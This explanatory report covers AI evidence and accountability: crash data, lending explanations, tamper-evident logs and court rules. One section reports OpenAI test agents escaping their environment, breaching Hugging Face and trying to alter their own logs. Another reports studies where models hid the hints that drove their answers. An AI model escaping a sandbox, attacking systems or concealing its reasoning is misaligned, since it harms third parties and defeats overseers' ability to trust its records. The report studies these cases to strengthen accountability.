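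A rough calculation shows how sensitive the estimate is to the human driver's assumed reaction time. If the car and the human both brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. So on these assumptions, Waymo's entire advantage comes from braking 0.3 seconds earlier. If the human driver reacted 0.15 seconds faster than in Waymo's model, the impact would be at about 11 mph instead of 14. If the driver reacted 0.15 seconds more slowly, it would be at nearly 17 mph.

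The starting speed matters even more. Waymo's comparison presumably has the human driving at 17 mph as well. On the same assumptions, a driver who had slowed to 12 mph because children were around would have stopped before reaching the girl. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time with young pedestrians nearby. Even a perfect model of human reactions could not settle that, because it covers only what happens after the child appears.

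The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). They confirm that the car was travelling at 17 mph and that it braked, but they give no impact speed and no comparison with a human driver. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in less than two seconds at 17 mph. The speed log should therefore show whether the car was already above 15 mph before it left the zone. Waymo's published figures do not show this.

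The NTSB had video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car. The school's video is valuable because a car's log contains only what the car's sensors and software picked up. The log can show when the software registered a pedestrian, but an investigator needs to see what was visible at the time to judge whether the software should have registered her sooner.

NHTSA asked for far more than Waymo had published. In questions that Waymo reproduced in its reply, the regulator requested all video from 30 seconds before contact to the end of the incident, synchronised with the car's speed, planned path and predictions of where other road users would go. It also asked for the exact software version, any delay in help from remote staff, and a short explanation of the decisions that led to the collision. Waymo also had to list relevant software changes from the previous three years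 and possible changes in the next 120 days. These requests are a good checklist for any company whose AI controls a machine.

The public had much less evidence. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said Waymo's recent record of being open with its data was not great, although he also thought the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. A company that publishes a comparison in its favour should also publish the assumptions behind it, since a regulator will ask for them anyway.

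Both federal investigations of the crash appear to still be open. NHTSA opened a separate query in November into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### The records of the Hugging Face incident

Waymo knew about its collision almost immediately, but a company with detailed logs can still be slow to notice what is in them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

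The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the company had logged more than 17,000 events but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI had records that could show who was behind the events in Hugging Face's log.

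On 27 June a monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in a previous test. Staff investigated, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI says the significance of what its staff had seen was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, but it accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In a lawsuit, a record of such an alert could help prove what the company knew before the harm. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging who assessed each problem, what evidence they used and what they decided. Those entries would show whether staff judged reasonably on the facts they had or failed to pass on a warning.

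OpenAI then let outsiders inspect its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third was on contract from another research group, Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They had about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files.

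OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident were out of scope, so the review can't establish whether the company responded well. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

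The data missed a small part of the relevant activity, and some of the times were reconstructions. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that some agents had also tried to delete or alter records of what they did. A company should therefore store its logs where the AI system can't change them. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

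Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict that affects most voluntary reviews. They worried that a harsh process might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The review is strong evidence of how the agents behaved, but OpenAI could not use it to show that its managers had acted properly. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company can give investigators this access only if it has saved the models and the training data.

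## Explanations of individual decisions

People whom an AI system has turned down usually want to know why, and a log contains only part of the answer. The lender's log for the 62-year-old records what happened: four months of unbroken income, a score of 588 and a cut-off of 600. To find the cause of the refusal, the lender has to test which factors, if different, would have changed the result. The lender also gives the applicant reasons, which a busy loan officer may have picked from a menu.

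Suppose a refusal letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, but the application was refused for a different reason. The applicant may waste months trying to earn more, even if the log is complete and the model worked as designed. In a lawsuit, the letter is also the one document the applicant already has, so an expert will compare all the other evidence with it.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

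Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company uses a purely automated process to make a decision that significantly affects them.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on how automated decisions must be explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

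The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse on the ground that the model is too complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it reached the actual result, if that differed from the one it had sent her.

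A company that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person affected may see. A rejected loan applicant may therefore never see the lender's model, but a judge could still compare the refusal letter with it.

The lender may also owe explanations to people whom the small banks refuse. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The lender's loan officer confirmed the 62-year-old's refusal within a minute, without opening the bank transactions, which weakens any argument that a person made the decision.

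### Article 86 of the AI Act and its start date

The AI Act adds a right for people affected by a decision to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*).

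Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, the article may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR. It should matter most when a person makes the decision with help from an AI system, for example when a loan officer at one of the small banks reads the transactions and refuses a loan partly because of the score.

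The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. That was the Act's general start date, and Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments left it unchanged for duties they did not specifically address. The amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows.

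But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until 2 December 2027, a deployer can argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk, so the right cannot yet apply to one. The amendments on EUR-Lex also exempt systems already on the market, which could delay the right further for models whose design has not changed significantly. An applicant who relied only on Article 86 before December 2027 would have a difficult case, but the lender would gain little from winning that argument if it already owed the applicant an explanation under the GDPR.

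### Notices of refused credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give applicants reasons for adverse credit decisions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the original argument for this requirement, which was that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and that applicants can learn how to improve their credit.

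A lender must state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB warned that a lender using AI cannot tick reasons on the bureau's sample form unless they are the real ones. That warning was guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

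However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. "Length of unbroken income" could therefore be an acceptable reason in the United States, although it would confuse an applicant who had worked for 40 years. The CJEU's standard would probably require the lender to say more.

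### Two explanations that fit the same log

Two employees could read the lender's log and write different letters. One notices the four months of unbroken income and concludes that the applicant's income history was too short. The other notices the €8,000 loan and the €1,900 monthly income and concludes that the applicant asked for too much. Both explanations are plausible and based on entries in the log.

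The lender can choose between them with a counterfactual test, changing one input at a time and rerunning its saved copy of version 3.0. It should first rerun the application unchanged. If the score is not 588, the reconstruction is incomplete and the lender cannot rely on the other results. The scores below are invented.

| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 588 | Refuse |
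| Loan of €1,000 instead of €8,000 | 596 | Refuse |
| Monthly income of €3,000 instead of €1,900 | 595 | Refuse |
| 24 months of unbroken income instead of 4 | 631 | Accept |

Loan size and income had small effects, but the model would have refused the applicant even with a tiny loan or a much higher income. The test therefore shows that the second letter gave the wrong main reason. The lender should also test plausible combinations, since changing two factors together can sometimes change a decision when changing either one alone does not.

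An accurate letter could now read: "You scored 588 and needed 600. We counted only four months of unbroken income because you received none in November. With 24 months, you would have scored 631." This is close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, and it lets the applicant point out that the gap fell between their last salary payment and their first pension payment.

The test can't show whether the lender discriminated by age. The model has no age input to change, and almost the only people affected by a gap before a first pension are those who have just retired. To find out, the lender would need to compare many applicants. It should also keep the results of every test it runs, not only the most favorable one.

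### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is accurate

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank's mortgage chatbot does this, the stored text may not reflect what determined the answer, even though it looks like an ideal explanation because the model produced it at the time.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate. When training led models to exploit hints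 for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that invented a derivation. Researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps led to 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the steps fit.

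Other tests have found higher rates of disclosure. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence on its answer 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged answer keys obtained without permission most often (79.4%) and answers they had supposedly given before least often (35.5%).

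These figures depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient or the model had changed. A company cannot apply a percentage from any of these studies to its own chatbot.

A keyword search also suggested that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. If the bank stores only what the customer saw, it may lose the reasoning text, which is more revealing.

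*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found inaccurate reasoning even without planted hints, which are artificial. One warning sign was a model giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with different arguments each time.

Some reasoning may also deserve more trust than these results suggest. When written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, it may only be incomplete, according to research described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The reasoning in a long mortgage calculation may therefore be more trustworthy than three paragraphs justifying a simple yes or no.

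The bank can check a stated reason with the same kind of counterfactual test that the lender used. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests for language models. In one example, a short program produced random numbers between 2 and 11, but Google's Gemma model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the labels "max" and "min" had misled it, so they changed them to "a" and "b". They ran each version 30 times because a language model's answers vary. The error appeared in 26 answers with the original labels and in one with the new labels. A full investigation cost about $1–2, so a bank could afford to test every serious complaint.

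Karvonen and colleagues did not treat the written explanations from these investigations as ground truth, because many were probably partly wrong. Another AI predicted the test results no better with three tools for reading a model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The researchers also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, but a different model given the same training predicted those answers just as well. They therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its behaviour. If the bank asks its chatbot in November why it recommended a mortgage in March, the chatbot's answer is only a guess.

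### What stored reasoning text can prove

Stored reasoning can prove that the system produced certain words at a certain time, if the record is authentic. It can also show that a fact was available to the model, suggest which counterfactual tests to run, and help prove what the company knew. If the reasoning repeatedly described customers as risky because they were close to retirement, and staff read it, the bank would struggle to claim that it had no warning. Even then, the text alone would not prove that being close to retirement changed any particular answer.

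The bank should not offer the text as proof that the stated reasons determined the answer. The lack of any mention of age is also weak evidence that age played no part. Suppose an expert initially thinks there is a 50% chance that age influenced a recommendation. If the model would mention age in 70% of the cases where it mattered and in no others, an explanation that omits age lowers the chance to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%. If the model would mention age in only 25% of the cases where it mattered, the chance falls only to about 43%. Rerunning the saved conversation with only the customer's age changed would be much better evidence.

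### The case for simple models in disputed decisions

The lender could avoid much of this work with a model that people can read. On a traditional scorecard, each fact about the applicant earns a fixed number of points, and the total is the score. The log could record that four months of income earned 43 points fewer than 24 months would have. The applicant's lawyer could check the arithmetic by hand, even if the lender had lost its saved copy of the software. This is a big advantage for decisions that people are likely to challenge.

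A simple model may predict less accurately than a complex one, which would lead the lender to refuse more good borrowers or accept more bad ones. The lender should test for this on its own data. Black and colleagues argue that several models can usually predict equally well, which suggests that one of them may be a scorecard. If a scorecard performs almost as well as the complex model on past loans, it is probably the better choice for a lender that expects to defend its refusals.

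However, a scorecard would not have prevented the error in the 62-year-old's case, because the income calculator would have given it the same misleading figure of four months.

Simple models also perform poorly on tasks such as ranking emergency calls, where callers can describe the same symptom in hundreds of ways. The ambulance software could still use a language model to extract a few facts, such as chest pain and trouble breathing, and apply a fixed rule to set the priority. Young describes a similar method in which a model translates a question into computer code and a program solves it, although the method does not work for open-ended reasoning. If the software ranked a man with chest pain too low, the company could at least check whether the language model had missed the symptom or the rule had given it too little weight.

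## Proving that a record is authentic and complete

A rejected applicant's lawyer can challenge the lender's log, because the lender controls the computers that hold it and could have altered it in the eight months between the refusal and the newspaper story. If somebody edited the entry in October, the lender's counterfactual tests would explain the edited entry instead of the actual decision.

The lender may have to establish four separate things about its entry for 17 March.

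| Property | What it means for this entry | What cryptography can support |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The entry came from the lender's scoring system, and nobody typed it up later. | A signature ties the entry to a key that the system holds. |
| Unaltered | The entry is the same as when the system stored it. | A hash reveals any change, if an outsider holds an earlier hash. |
| Complete | The log contains every application and every step. | Hashes can reveal that someone removed a stored entry, but not that an event never reached the log. |
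| True | The applicant really had only four months of unbroken income. | Nothing |

The figure of four months was misleading from the start, but the entry could still pass every cryptographic check.

### Hash functions and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called its hash. The common SHA-256 produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. It should be practically impossible to find two files with the same hash or to work back from a hash to the file.

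Short entries are an exception, because anyone can guess them. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Hashing dates of birth therefore does not make a log anonymous unless the software adds secret random characters first.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

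h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting hash. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry in the log and on the order of the entries.

Suppose the lender's log has 1,000 entries, and entry 400 records that the loan officer confirmed the refusal without opening the bank transactions. In October an employee changes "without" to "after".

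1. An auditor recalculates h(400) from h(399) and the edited entry. The result does not match the stored h(400).
2. The employee could replace the stored h(400) as well. But the software calculated h(401) from the old h(400), so the mismatch moves to entry 401.
3. The employee could go on to replace every hash up to h(1000). The log is then consistent again, but its latest hash is different from before.

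Replacing all those hashes is easy. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that recording an entry in a hash chain took about 22 millionths of a second, so a program could rebuild these 601 entries in about 13 milliseconds. Nakrani acknowledges that a chain alone does not protect against someone who controls the storage and rebuilds it. The lender's chain is convincing evidence only if somebody outside the lender has a copy of an earlier hash.

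The employee might instead look for a false log with the same latest hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that finding one is as hard as breaking the hash function. If two different logs of equal length have the same latest hash, then at the last step where their inputs differ, two different inputs must have produced the same hash.

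The proof holds only while the hash function is secure. Researchers have broken MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions that companies once used widely. A company that needs its records for decades should therefore rehash its old logs with a newer function, and have an outsider date the result, before the old function fails.

### Merkle trees

Suppose the log has grown to about a million entries, and the applicant's lawyer wants proof that one early entry belongs to it. With a chain, the lawyer would need every later entry. Even if the lender sent only the hashes of those entries, they would total about 34 megabytes.

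A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 entries reaches the root in 20 rounds.

To prove that the entry belongs, the lender supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The hashes are 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The lawyer combines the entry and the hashes step by step and checks that the result matches the root, without seeing any other customer's application.

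The 640 bytes prove only that this entry is in the log. The log might also contain another entry about the same applicant, or the lender might have left one out before building the tree.

### Signatures, timestamps and deposits with an outsider

The lender's server digitally signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The auditor must get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could supply a new key along with a forged log.

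A signature does not prove when the lender signed, so the lender can also send the root to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the time and signs the two together. The lender sends only the root, so the authority never sees the log. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, a timestamp from an approved ("qualified") provider creates a presumption that its date is accurate and that the data has not changed since. This would be a cheap way for the lender to prove that its February test report existed in February.

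The lender could also give its latest hash to an auditor or a customer, or publish it. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a hash every week in the classified section of *The New York Times*. A forger would have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries to backdate a record.

Some companies use a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compared blockchains with signed hashes, timestamp authorities and public append-only logs, and concluded that a blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral party to trust. The lender and the small banks already have contracts, so they can name a timestamp authority in them.

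A deposit protects only the entries that came before it, and only from later changes. If the lender deposits a hash at midnight, someone could still change the 14:03 entry before then without leaving a trace. The lender should deposit hashes on a fixed schedule, so that a missing deposit is a warning. It must also keep the log, because a hash without the log proves only that some log existed.

### What these methods leave open

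| Gap | How it could happen at the lender | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An event never reaches the log | A loan officer refuses someone by phone without using the system. | Compare the log with refusal letters and the data supplier's invoices. |
| An entry disappears before storage | The server crashes just after it shows a score. | Save the entry before showing the score. |
| The content is false | The data supplier labels a pension as a transfer. | Check a sample against the original bank statements. |
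| Someone steals the signing key | A former employee signs invented entries. | Deposit hashes often, so that entries from before the theft stay protected. |
| The owner rebuilds the chain | An employee edits entry 400 and replaces every later hash. | Compare the chain with a hash that an outsider holds. |

The best way to show that a log is complete is usually to compare it with an independent record. If a lender posted 1,240 refusal letters in March and its log contains 1,228 refusals, 12 decisions are missing, even if the log passes every cryptographic check. A match does not prove that the log is complete, but an employee who wanted to hide a refusal would have to falsify both records.

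### Costs and failure tests of recent systems

Nakrani's system uses a plain hash chain. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, deleted, reordered or inserted entries, and the system detected every change. Nakrani describes this as a check that the software works as designed, since a hash chain always reveals such changes unless someone rebuilds it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a harder test on a recorder for AI agents that combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree and deposits on a blockchain. They attacked a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the final entry, because no later hash depends on it, but adding the Merkle tree made those changes detectable.

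Neither the chain nor the tree detected any of the ten forks, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so nobody can detect a fork by examining only one. The system detected all ten when deposits were used. Without deposits, the lender could show one log to its supervisor and another to a small bank.

Each entry took about 48 millionths of a second to record and needed 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that making a deposit after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Their recorder cannot detect actions that an agent takes without going through it.

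Software often returns an answer before saving the record to disk, so a power cut in between destroys the record. Waiting for the disk prevents this but slows the system. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) tested a prototype that took a median of 0.14 milliseconds per request without waiting and 16 milliseconds with waiting. Its capacity fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. That is still about 20 million a day, far more than the lender needs, so the lender's system should wait for the disk.

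The prototype also issues a signed receipt for each decision, which records whether the entry had been saved to disk. If the small banks keep their receipts, they can challenge the lender to produce the matching entries, so the lender cannot remove an embarrassing entry without being noticed.

Beshane acknowledges that the released software did not reproduce performance claims made in an earlier paper on the system. A company that buys such a system should test it by attacking a copy of its own log before relying on the supplier's figures.

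### How American courts admit these records

In a US federal court, the lender would mainly have to satisfy the rules on hearsay and authentication. Most disputes over business records don't involve hash functions.

The hearsay rule generally excludes a statement made outside court when it is offered to prove that what it asserts is true, but Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time, and the company must have kept such records as a regular practice. The other side can have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way the company prepared it is untrustworthy.

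The credit committee's February approval record would probably qualify as a business record, but the memo that the head of risk wrote in November, after the newspaper story, probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 case about an accident at a railway crossing, the US Supreme Court did not let the railway use its train driver's statement as evidence, because such statements were mainly useful for litigation rather than for running trains. The applicant's lawyer could still use the November memo against the lender, because the hearsay rule does not bar the use of a party's own statements against it.

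Entries that a computer makes by itself are easier to admit as evidence, because hearsay has to come from a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker was not hearsay if Google Earth had placed it automatically from GPS coordinates. A marker that a person had placed and labelled would be hearsay. By the same reasoning, the score of 588 is not hearsay, but a loan officer's typed comment is.

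The lender must also authenticate its records. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a record is what the lender says it is. For an automated system, the lender can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for data copied from a device, usually by showing that the hashes of the original and the copy match. Under both rules, the lender must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object.

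These certificates do not prove that the log was unaltered before it was copied. If an expert copies the lender's disk in December and the hashes match, the copy is identical to the disk in December, but an employee could have edited the log in October. The applicant can also still argue that the content is wrong.

### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

A different problem arises when a company offers an AI system's conclusion as evidence. Under Rule 702, a human expert who gives an opinion must show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. That rule does not clearly apply if a witness without expertise presents the output of an AI system.

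The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 applied the standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters thought that term too broad. Some thought the rule premature, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

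In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for the time being and redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

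In June the judiciary's Standing Committee, which reviews proposed rules, sent proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

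The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing evidence rules are mostly adequate. But he agrees that they leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Rule 707 would probably not affect most event logs. If the lender offers the score of 588 to show what its model did in March, the score is a fact about the model, not an expert opinion. The score is much closer to an expert opinion if the lender uses it to prove that the applicant was unlikely to repay. The rule could also matter if a company had an AI system read a million log entries and presented the resulting timeline without an expert.

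The committee is also considering a rule on deepfakes, meaning convincing AI forgeries. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the working draft of Rule 901(c), which the committee discussed on 15 October and has not approved. Someone who alleges an AI forgery would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely authentic than not, and a witness who recognised it would not usually be enough.

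The draft could also apply to a chatbot transcript or an approval email, because it is not limited to pictures and recordings. The committee's reporter has suggested facts that could support an allegation, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held a file. A hash deposited on the day would be a strong answer to most of these. The problem still seems uncommon in federal courts. Brinsa reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges in a January survey said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That count excludes any forgeries that nobody questioned.

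### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon was an accounting system that the British company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, built for the Post Office. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters were prosecuted, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself.

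English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant who could point to a specific fault could make the prosecution prove that the system was reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, so a sub-postmaster could often offer only a denial and an unexplained shortfall.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but the trial went ahead without much of it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. That year, staff of the Post Office and Fujitsu had met to discuss a bug that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches. One option was to alter the branches' figures remotely. According to the notes, this could raise questions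 about tampering, and the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

Hundreds of sub-postmasters later sued the Post Office, which at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a list of faults and how to deal with them. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that the original version of the system was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Some transactions that Fujitsu inserted would have looked as if the sub-postmaster had made them.

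In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in a single judgment. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Better cryptography would not have prevented most of this. Fujitsu already used digital seals to detect changes to its archived transaction data, but a seal cannot correct an entry that was false when the system made it. In 2015, for example, Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash delivery four times because the screen stayed open when a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, pressed Enter. This created a false shortfall of £24,000, even though all four entries could have been authentic and unaltered.

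Two other kinds of record would have helped the defendants far more. A dated list of known errors and the branches they affected could have given them the evidence to challenge the presumption. A log of every remote change, naming the Fujitsu employee responsible, could have shown which transactions the defendants had not made. The lender needs both kinds of record for its scoring model. If an engineer corrects an application by hand, the log must not attribute the correction to the loan officer.

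### Reform of the presumption in England and Wales

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement in 1997 because it thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the requirement, and the courts went back to presuming that computers worked. Horizon is strong evidence against the Law Commission's reasoning, because its errors looked like missing money.

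In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The call closed that April, and the government kept the presumption while it considered the responses. The ministry wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. The distinction makes sense, since requiring prosecutors to bring a software expert for every text message would be unworkable. But it will be hard to apply to AI, because a phone may now rewrite a message or alter a photograph before anyone saves it.

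Returning to the old rule could also fail, because a witness can sincerely certify that a computer was working without knowing about a rare bug. In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose its known errors, security arrangements and records of changes. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. This is a better response to Horizon, because defendants would get the records they need before having to identify a fault. It would mean little extra work for a well-run company, which would already have those records.

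## How long records are kept, and when deletion must stop

The law often lets a company delete records long before the time limit for a claim runs out, so the company can legally destroy its best evidence. Once a lawsuit is likely, continuing this routine deletion can be misconduct.

### The periods in European law

| Record or right | Period | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, quality management documents and declaration of conformity (AI Act, Article 18) | 10 years | When the provider puts the system on the market or into service |
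| Event logs (Articles 19 and 26) | At least 6 months, unless another law sets a different period | Not specified, but presumably when the system makes the entry |
| Time limit for a claim under the Product Liability Directive | 3 years | When the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible |
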